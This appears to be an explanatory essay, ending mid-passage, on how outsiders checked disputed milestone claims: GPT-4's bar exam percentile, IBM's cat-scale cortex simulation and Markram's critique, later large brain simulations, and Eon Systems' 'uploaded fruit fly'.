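# Disputed AI and brain simulation milestones and how outsiders checked them

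## What a milestone claim says and what it takes to check it

A milestone claim is a public statement that a system has reached a named level of ability for the first time. Companies and laboratories have made such claims about simulating brains, playing games, passing professional exams and solving open problems in mathematics. Outsiders who examined these claims have confirmed some and found others overstated. An overclaim is a milestone claim that goes beyond its evidence, whatever its makers intended. An outside check, or audit, is an examination by people who neither made the claim nor answer to those who did.

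Interest and funding in artificial intelligence follow test results. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the most advanced AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods in a 1987 speech-transcription test by the US defence research agency DARPA, and the result helped dry up funding for years. In 2012 a neural network's win at ImageNet, an image-classification contest, set off the deep-learning boom.

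### The parts of a claim

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a score "around the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. This claim has six parts, and any one of them can be wrong on its own.

An early version of GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. The exam has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer exercises in which candidates draft a legal document from supplied materials. The score put the model at roughly the 90th percentile of human candidates, while the older GPT-3.5 was at roughly the 10th. The stated conclusion was "human-level performance" on professional tests, which could easily lead readers to think that the model can do a lawyer's work.

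Announcements rarely have room for the test conditions. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's collaborators ran the exam. They took the essay questions from the July 2022 exam and the multiple-choice questions from a practice exam sold by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the test. They lightly reworded the essay questions and gave them to the model one sub-question at a time, because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and an attorney, then agreed on the grades. The paper discloses all of this, but no human candidate takes the exam under these conditions, and readers couldn't infer them from the score of 298.

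### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. One benchmark in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, consists of 608 four-option bar exam questions, and the score is the share answered correctly. The grader is whatever determines whether an answer is correct. Here it is an answer key, but for an essay it would be a person or another model.

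A held-out set consists of test tasks that the developer never sees, so nobody can have trained or tuned the system on them. OpenAI used the term more loosely in 2023. For most multiple-choice exams, it collected tests in pairs, used one to adjust its method, and ran the other once for the final score. This guards against tuning to the test, but because OpenAI had both exams, it needed a separate check for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test.

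The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Test-time compute is the computation a model is allowed to use to answer, not counting its training. Replication means running a test again to see whether it produces the same number.

An ablation removes one component of a system to test how much the result depends on it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a language model's first perfect score on an officially released Law School Admission Test and examines what drove performance in eight models. Changing the prompt, shuffling the answer options and drawing several answers per question made no meaningful difference. Removing the reasoning that the models write out before they answer lowered the strongest models' performance by up to 8 percentage points. At least part of their performance therefore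 came from test-time compute, the computation used to produce that reasoning.

### Why benchmarks worked and why they now fail

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts the history of benchmarks. A benchmark splits data into two parts. People can do anything they like with the training part, and their models are ranked on the test part. Statistical theory called for keeping the test part locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed over the same images for years. In theory, this should have produced models that fitted the quirks of the test and little else.

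According to Hardt, this did so little harm because the ranking of models holds even when their scores change. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10. The accuracy scores changed, but the order of the models stayed the same. Other researchers assembled a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same order again. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human exams, accepts benchmarks when they are used to rank models that learned from the same data.

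Absolute scores, unlike rankings such as "better than last year's model", tend not to carry over from one test to the next. This is a problem for milestone claims such as "in the top 10% of test takers", which report an absolute score on a human scale.

With language models, even the rankings have become unreliable. The models learn from huge scrapes of the web, so nobody outside the developer knows how much of each model's training was relevant to the test, and a worse model may rank higher because it had more of it. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order at the top. And as models overtake the people who grade them, researchers turn to other models as judges, which favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but Hardt writes that when the model under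 test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction gains no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

### Errors, misreadings and fraud

Most gaps between a claim and its evidence have more ordinary causes than lying. Some are honest errors, and OpenAI's report lists a few. A bug cut the model's responses short on two mathematics contests, so the company fixed it and reran them. Parts of a benchmark named BIG-bench had gotten into the training data, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. Some errors make the model look worse. In 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on their own final exams. They forgot to give it a key part of one exam's instructions, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025), and o3 received one of its lowest grades on that exam.

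Other gaps appear when news reports repeat the claim. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 took every section of the July 2022 exam, but only the written parts came from that exam. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a news item from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, reported that the model scored "a 75 percent on the bar exam", which put it in the 90th percentile. The 75 percent was its accuracy on the multiple-choice half, while the percentile was based on its combined score.

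Fraud requires that somebody knew the statement was false. Re-analysing scores cannot establish that, so proving fraud takes documents or testimony about what people knew at the time.

### Who checks, and what independence requires

Rival scientists check a claim by rerunning the experiment or rebuilding its test set. Benchmark owners hold the answers and can compare all the models tested on their benchmark. Hobbyists have spare time and expert knowledge of a narrow subject, such as a single video game. Professional evaluators also test models, and some governments run their own testing institutes.

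A checker should have no stake in the answer, and the original bar exam test did not meet that requirement. Katz and Bommarito worked with the legal technology company Casetext, whose co-founder Pablo Arredondo is one of the paper's four authors. LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that Casetext had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI ran the contamination check itself, on training data that it does not disclose. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it means the test was part of the claim rather than an outside check on it.

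Competitors also have a stake in the result. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) is a press release reporting that the company's own legal AI product answered all 200 multiple-choice questions on a bar practice exam correctly and beat three rivals. Descrybe published its method, invited others to repeat the test and conceded that the questions might have been in the training data of any of the four systems, including its own. This openness partly makes up for the lack of independence, because a hostile reader can redo the work. A checker also needs the freedom to publish an unwelcome answer and enough access to repeat the step in doubt. For the bar exam, the access needed was only public score tables, a purchased set of practice questions and the use of GPT-4.

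### The bar exam score, re-analysed

Two months after GPT-4's release, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, posted *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023). In the journal version, Martínez (2024) first looks for the source of GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure and does not find it. The examiners publish no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. OpenAI's report cites score distributions for other exams, but not for this one. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned in a footnote a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration".

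The most likely source is a chart from Illinois, which used to release percentiles for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July chart. The percentiles differ because people who failed in July retake the exam in February, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-time takers. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* describes the same pattern in 2026.

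Martínez then estimated where a score would fall among first-time candidates only, and among those who passed.

| Exam score | February takers | July takers | First-time takers | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th | 53rd | 31st |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd | 74th | 62nd |

The last two columns come from a short calculation. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match, so Martínez took the average total to be twice that, or 287.6. He assumed scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width, the standard deviation σ, from the formula σ = (x − μ) / z. Here x is New York's pass mark, μ is the average, and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark must be from the average for the curve to reproduce New York's failure rate. The table implies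 a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it ahead of some 62% of first-time takers.

For those who passed, remove everyone below 270, the commonest pass mark. That takes out about 31% of first-timers. Of the remaining 69%, GPT-4 beats 31 points' worth, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract has 48%, which is the table's figure for a score of 300.)

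Katz and colleagues report that the model scored 297 and OpenAI reports 298, a difference that barely affects its percentile. Among July test takers, raising the score from 290 to 300 raises the percentile by only 11 points. Comparing a score of 300 with those who passed, instead of with all February test takers, lowers the percentile by 42 points.

Of the new figures, the July estimate, which puts GPT-4's actual score at the 68th percentile, needs the fewest assumptions, though it rests on an Illinois exam that was not quite the Uniform Bar Exam. The other two assume that scores follow a bell curve, with a spread worked out from first-time takers' average score and a single state's pass rate. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Even so, some downward correction seems hard to avoid. If the 90th percentile did come from a February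 chart, it was accurate for people who took the February exam, but that is not the group most readers would picture when they read "test takers".

Martínez also tested the score itself. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. The prompt affected the score somewhat. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples.

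The essay score is the least reliable part of GPT-4's bar exam result. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed guide for each question and calibrate themselves on 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them. Katz and colleagues instead compared the model's answers with "good" answers released by Maryland, whose marks are not public. They did not grade blind at first, though they later had other lawyers look at blinded samples. If their essay score is right, GPT-4 was at the 48th percentile of July test takers on the written half and the 86th on multiple choice. An essay score nine points lower would have put it at the 31st percentile on the written half.

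The claim that GPT-4 passed still holds. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so only very large errors in the essay grades would change that result. The improvement over GPT-3.5 also holds, from about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers to the 62nd. This is roughly what we would expect from Hardt's account, in which the ranking of models is reliable even though their position on the human scale is not.

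A better design settles the comparison group in advance. The Maryland professors grade models on the same curve as the students who took the same exam, and Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) report grades from A+ to B+ for GPT-5.5 in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* Even with such a design, the same results can still be described in different ways. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models and a group of students on Thai bar essays. It notes that its data would allow either the claim that the models are "at the median student level" or the claim that they "underperform the pass rate of human candidates".

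GPT-4's bar exam result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. By March 2026, the three general-purpose models in Descrybe's test were answering 177 to 187 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions correctly, compared with about 151 for GPT-4. Whether a high exam score shows that a model can do a lawyer's work is still open to dispute. Martínez points out that the bar exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' daily work does not consist of multiple-choice questions. In July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results on professional legal assignments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual grading criteria but met every criterion on only 14.2% of the assignments.

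## Cortex simulations: counting neurons and reproducing a brain

In November 2009, IBM announced a computer simulation of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, on a larger scale than a cat's cortex. Within a week, the head of a competing project called the announcement a hoax. The two sides mostly agreed that IBM had built a huge network of very simple model neurons, but they disagreed about whether its size justified the comparison to a cat.

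### How a cortical simulation works

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to contact points called synapses, where it makes thousands of other neurons slightly more or less likely to spike.

Most very large simulations use point neurons, which have no shape or branches. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

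τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

V is the neuron's voltage, I is the current entering through its synapses, and R converts that current into a voltage. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, while the second pushes it away. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

The computer solves the equation in small time steps. Say a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, is now at −60, and receives input worth 20 millivolts, with a τ of 20 milliseconds. Its voltage rises by (−5 + 20) / 20, or 0.75 millivolts, in a one-millisecond step. If the input stays the same, the neuron reaches a threshold of −50 millivolts after about 22 milliseconds.

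A supercomputer splits the neurons among its processors, and each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons. When a neuron fires, its processor sends a short message to every processor that holds one of its targets. The receiving processor looks up the synapses involved, waits as long as a real spike would take to travel, and adds the current to each target. If synapse strengths can change, it also adjusts them according to which of the two connected neurons fired first.

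After an earlier simulation at the scale of a rat's cortex, Modha (2007), the head of IBM's project, explained that synapses account for most of the memory, computing and communication. To run that simulation at close to real time on a machine with 8 terabytes of memory, the group could use at most 16 bytes of storage per synapse, 175 arithmetic operations per synapse per second and 66 bytes per spike message. Researchers state the speed of such a run as a slowdown. A machine that needs 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity runs 100 times slower than real time.

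The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005, used far more detailed neurons. Its modellers took the branching shapes of real neurons and cut them into short segments, or compartments. Each compartment i has its own voltage:

C · dVᵢ/dt = −I_channels + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + I_synapses

Here C is the charge the membrane stores per unit of voltage, I_channels is the current flowing out through pores in the membrane, and the sum is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments. An input's location makes no difference in a point neuron, but in a branching neuron, two inputs close together can amplify each other, and an input far from the cell body may fade before reaching it.

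Modelling neurons in detail matters for at least some purposes. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate one detailed model of a cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to match its spikes to the millisecond. But simulating that detail takes a lot of computing power. Blue Brain's best-known model, published in 2015, covers about 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

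### What IBM simulated

IBM's paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, describes simulations run on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The largest model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses according to the announcement by Modha (2009), though the paper's abstract gives 8.87 trillion synapses. A cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and a little over six trillion synapses, so the model exceeded it on both counts. Dawn had about 17 bytes of memory for each simulated synapse, which suggests that memory limited the model's size.

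The simulation used point neurons slightly more detailed than the one above, because their firing rate could adapt. The synapses reproduced four kinds of channel found in cortex and could strengthen or weaken with use.

No connectome, or map of which neurons connect to which, existed for a cat, so IBM's group used statistics. Anatomists had estimated how often each type of neuron in the cat's visual cortex connects to each other type, and most of the model's wiring followed those estimates. The model also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. Modha wrote that the group was still working on dividing the simulated cortex into areas, such as visual and motor cortex, and on adding the long-range connections between them. The simulation on Dawn was therefore a large amount of generic cortex without a cat's specialised areas.

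The group compared the model with biology only coarsely. A stimulus spread through the layers in a pattern that Modha called remarkably similar to experiments, and different populations responded after delays that matched those in real cortex. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep or quiet waking, and produced rhythms in two familiar frequency bands. These results are real, but many different networks could produce the same waves and rhythms. Nobody tested whether the model could see, learn a task or control a body, and Modha wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat". In the demonstration film, the input was the IBM logo, and Modha warned viewers that the model was not learning it.

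### From the paper to the headlines

The paper's subtitle, "Cortical Simulations with 10^9 Neurons, 10^13 Synapses", gives orders of magnitude. In its press release, *Computer Based on Insights From The Brain Moves Closer to Reality* (2009), IBM turned these into "1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion individual learning synapses". The largest model had more neurons and fewer synapses than this, but neither difference changes the comparison with a cat.

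IBM's claim about speed is a more serious problem, because it stretches the meaning of "near real time" a long way. IBM announced the "first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" above cat scale. According to Modha's own page from the same day, the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about two to seventeen minutes. Elsewhere the page gives a figure of 83 times slower. The speed depends partly on how often the neurons fire, because every spike means more messages. The group's 2007 rat-scale run, also called near real time, was only 10 times slower than real time, although it updated the neurons every millisecond and the cat-scale run updated them ten times as often.

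News reports dropped the qualifiers from the phrase "scale of a cat cortex". CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) said IBM had replicated the cortex of "your average house cat". Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011), whose headline continued "and All of the Cat Brain", reported that the group had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. IBM had not simulated the brain stem or the cerebellum, which holds most of the neurons in a mammal's brain.

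The paper also won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards performance in supercomputing. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, explains that the team won in the special category, for innovative techniques that achieved new levels of performance on a real application. The judges assessed how well the program used the machine, so the award is good evidence of that but not of how closely the simulation matched a cat's cortex.

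Modha (2012) reported a further IBM simulation, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, that ran 388 times slower than real time. A later run that year reached about 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain has. This time IBM said it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. The simulated neurons were components of a planned computer chip, and each had only about 250 synapses, compared with more than 5,000 in the cat-scale model.

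### Markram's letter

Days after the 2009 announcement, Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and let the press see the letter. Burt (2009) covered it for the trade press in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, and jbenet (2012) later posted a copy online. Markram was an expert on the subject and also a competitor for the same attention and funding. His relationship with IBM was closer than "rival" suggests, because Blue Brain ran on a supercomputer it had bought from IBM. The letter's six numbered points vary a lot in quality.

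Markram first writes that the neurons are points, with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that they leave out "99.999% of the brain". He is right about the branches and channels, and Modha describes the neurons similarly on his page, as "single-compartment" and "phenomenological". But Markram's letter gives no basis for the percentage. He also dismisses the synapses as "totally trivial", which is hard to reconcile with their four kinds of channel and a learning rule that he says he discovered.

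He then argues that such simulations had been around for decades and that simulating a billion points takes only a big enough computer. The size was indeed not new. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion point neurons on 27 processors, taking 50 days to produce one second of activity. He could not store that many synapses, so the program regenerated them each time it needed them. IBM's model kept trillions of synapses in memory, where learning could change them, and ran thousands of times faster. This was a real advance in computing, though it shows little about how a cat's brain works.

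Markram's third point, the easiest to check, is that IBM's simulator was no innovation because existing programs such as NEST could do the same "immediately, this very second". Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) put NEST's largest benchmark networks at about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. But NEST's developers first reached that size in 2013, on Japan's K computer, after reworking how the program stores connections. It took four years and a lot of engineering, so Markram was wrong on this point.

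Markram also calls the simulation "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's, and says that no qualified neuroscientist would disagree. An ant has roughly a quarter of a million neurons, so by neuron count the comparison with ants is absurd. Markram presumably meant another kind of complexity, but he doesn't say how to measure it. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist outside Markram's project who studies connectomes, agreed with him about the cat. He wrote in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that the supposed mouse and cat simulations were "not even in the ballpark". But IBM's paper claimed a simulation at the scale of a cat's cortex, while Markram was attacking the claim that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. That claim came from headlines that IBM's press release had made easy to write.

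Finally, Markram accuses Modha of misusing the term "reverse engineering" and of borrowing the sequence of mouse, rat, cat and human as a publicity stunt. Modha's page makes clear that the species names came from counts of neurons and synapses, so they described size, but they invited misunderstanding. Nobody can tell from the simulation whether Modha chose them to benefit from Blue Brain's fame.

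Modha had already conceded much of this in his announcement, where he wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. In 2011, he and his colleagues defended simple neurons more fully. They argued that because neurons communicate in spikes, a network that reproduced the timing of the brain's spikes would reproduce its computation, whatever else it left out. They acknowledged that other researchers thought this impossible without modelling branches and ion channels. They also said that nobody should expect cognition to emerge spontaneously from the simulation, which they described as a tool for testing theories.

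I find this a reasonable defence of the method, but it sets a standard that the cat-scale model did not meet.

 It matched the brain's rhythms and response delays, while the timing of individual spikes went untested.

### Markram's own ten-year promise

In July 2009, four months before the letter, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He said that if it worked, he would send a hologram to speak at the conference. In a more careful version, from a magazine article quoted on The Brains Blog, he expected to model a complete human brain on one machine in "ten years or less" if computing speeds kept growing and energy efficiency improved.

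Seung asked how anyone could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. He thought Blue Brain's potentially fatal flaw was that it had no well-defined criterion for success. Researchers might recognise a perfect simulation by its behaviour, but that wouldn't help them tell whether an early, partial one was on the right track. Adding detail does not solve this problem, because someone has to measure or guess the values for every added ion channel.

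Other neuroscientists had similar doubts when Markram proposed the Human Brain Project, a European programme centred on simulation. Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes a meeting at which many found his approach cumbersome and far too detailed, and doubted he would run a project open to other ideas. One critic was Rodney Douglas, whose group had supplied the cat wiring data for IBM's model. The European Commission selected the project anyway in January 2013. The World Economic Forum's *Henry Markram* puts its expected funding at more than 1 billion over ten years, with researchers at 80 institutions.

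The conflict became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour) from the core of their plans for the next phase. More than 150 researchers sent the Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. They objected to the project's narrow scientific focus and opaque management, and threatened to boycott it unless there was an independent review.

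The project responded with a mediation process led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of Germany's Jülich research centre. Jülich was a partner in the project, so this was not strictly an outside check, but the March 2015 report supported the critics on most points. It called for new management and the return of cognitive neuroscience, and found that public statements had raised unrealistic expectations about simulating the brain. By then, the board had voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that included Markram.

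The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in September 2023. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, two computers built from brain-like circuits, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and simulation software. Clinicians were testing personalised brain models, which treat whole regions as units, to help plan epilepsy surgery. Nobody had simulated a human brain neuron by neuron in the detail that Markram had demanded of IBM.

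Markram can fairly say that he lost control of the project in 2015 and that it then changed its goals. But he continued to direct Blue Brain, and its largest detailed cortical model had 4.2 million rat neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. IBM's forecast also missed its date. Modha had predicted that a near real-time simulation at human scale might be possible in 2019, on a machine capable of a billion billion operations per second. The first publicly confirmed machine of that speed arrived in 2022. Anyone could see how far off Modha's forecast was, because he had named a number of neurons, a speed and a machine. Markram's promise of "a human brain" was harder to check because he hadn't said what would count as one.

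### The largest simulations of 2025 and 2026

Simulations with detailed neurons have since reached the scale of a whole mouse cortex. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the United States presented one with 9 million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, each with dozens of processor cores. Sixteen years earlier, IBM had simulated 180 times as many neurons on about the same number of single processors, which gives some idea of how much more computing power the branches require. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* specifies that the cortex is in a resting state, and a team member quoted in Dueweke's version calls the result "a technical milestone", neither of which suggests that the team had reproduced a working mouse brain.

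News reports still overstate the papers' results. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team had demonstrated a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex, 20 billion and 100 trillion, on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues wrote only that their results indicate such a size "can be reached" on JUPITER. They ran their largest networks on another machine, Leonardo, using up to 1,024 graphics processors. With 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses per processor, the total was about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, or roughly 1% of the neurons and 3% of the synapses that Futurism reported.

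For larger sizes, the team had four processors each build their share of a hypothetical larger network, and measured the time and memory this took. No spikes passed between neurons in these tests. This is a sensible way to plan a run, and the paper labels the results as estimates. The network was much simpler than a cortex, with two populations of neurons connected at random. The team also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's brain, which had 4.1 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time. They validated this model only by comparing its spikes with those from an earlier version of the same software, which can catch programming errors but doesn't test whether the model resembles a macaque's brain.

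By September 2026, a Chinese team had simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier Chinese model, the Digital Brain, had the same number of neurons in 2024 but about half as many synapses.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron |
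|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat scale (2009) | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 5,300 | Point |
| IBM, chip design (2012) | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 | Point |
| Blue Brain, rat (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,200 | Branching |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Branching |
| CerebroSim, human scale (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Point |

These simulations rank differently depending on the column of the table. IBM's chip design has 40 times as many neurons as its cat-scale model but less than twice as many synapses. No column measures how closely a simulation resembles the brain it is named after.

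CerebroSim takes its anatomy from brain scans, which divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in a block determines how many neurons it gets, and the estimated nerve fibres between blocks determine how likely their neurons are to connect. Below that level the wiring is random. The program draws the strengths and delays of the synapses from bell curves, and it regenerates each synapse from a random seed whenever a spike needs it, much as Izhikevich's did. In a test on part of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of its previous level. Regeneration works because the synapses never change, which also means the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues say they left learning out because there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

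Most of the team's evidence concerns computing performance, and its ablations measure time and memory. When the team quadrupled the number of nodes, the whole-brain run kept 94% of the ideal speed-up. The main loop took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper does not state how many seconds of brain activity this produced. Readers therefore cannot work out how much slower than real time the simulation ran, a figure IBM had published for its own simulation.

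The biological evidence is much weaker. The paper shows the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, under "normal" and "epilepsy" conditions. The authors describe the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered, but do not compare either plot with a recording from a person. Even so, they write that their system makes human-brain models "practical for mechanistic studies of brain disorders". Supporting that claim would require evidence that the simulated epilepsy behaves like the real disease, for instance that a drug known to stop seizures also stops them in the model.

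Feng and colleagues sometimes call their model "human-brain-scale", which their numbers support. Far more often they call it a "whole-brain" simulation, and their title uses the phrase "Whole-Brain Simulator". They acknowledge that no current method records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at the same time, so nobody has the data for a full comparison. They also report an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and fMRI scans, which track blood flow in working brains, and call this mismatch "a promising direction rather than a barrier".

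## The 2026 claim of an uploaded fly and how a brain emulation can be tested

Researchers who simulate a fruit fly's brain have a neuron-by-neuron map of its wiring, whereas IBM had to estimate the cat's. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that the company said ran on this map. The fly walks through a sandy arena towards slices of banana, stops to groom when dust gathers on it, walks on and starts to eat. Beside it, flickering dots form the shape of a fly's brain.

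On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called this "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" (reprinted by Human Progress). Millions of people saw the posts.

An emulation reproduces a system's behaviour by recreating its internal workings, as when a laptop program imitates an old games console well enough to run the original games. "Upload" is a stronger word because it suggests that the copy is in some sense the original animal. Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems published a far more cautious technical account. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an integration of existing models and warns against taking it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a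 fly does.

### From wiring map to model brain

To make a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain that Eon used, the corrections took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The finished map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It is in effect a table in which each entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table doesn't include the strength or speed of a synapse, or the electrical properties of a neuron.

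Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. (Philip Shiu now heads engineering at Eon.) They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave them all the same constants:

20 ms · dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest)

5 ms · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its incoming signal, both in millivolts. When neuron j fires, g in neuron i rises by 0.275 × Aᵢⱼ millivolts if j is excitatory and falls by the same amount if j is inhibitory. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Because g fades faster than v can respond, v rises by at most about 16% of the jump in g. A resting neuron therefore fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

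Software predicted which neurons were inhibitory based on the chemical transmitters they appeared to use. The team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model was crude but performed well. Stimulating the sugar sensors activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled weights. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons signaled attractive tastes. Experiments on live flies confirmed the prediction.

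### What the 91% measured

Andregg did not explain the 91% in his thread, and Eon's technical account omits it. It almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% agreed. The model had no body at the time. Its predictions concerned the circuits for feeding and antennal grooming, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it weakens the feeding response. The figure therefore does not measure how well a simulated fly walks.

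The researchers tested 106 of the 164 predictions in one screen. They used light to switch on one type of neuron at a time in live flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of Wissner-Gross's statement that it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But most of these neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did lift the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues were open about the imbalance and reported that accuracy fell to 84% without the screen. That is still a good result for a model with one tuned number, but it concerns neural circuits in a brain without a body.

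Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), published nine months later in December, still misapplies the 91% figure. It describes the neurons as driving a simulated body "to walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy".

### Attaching a body

The body was NeuroMechFly v2, a model from the Swiss university EPFL with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a real fly. It already had working virtual eyes and antennae, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes. Eon connected it to the brain model in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

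1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
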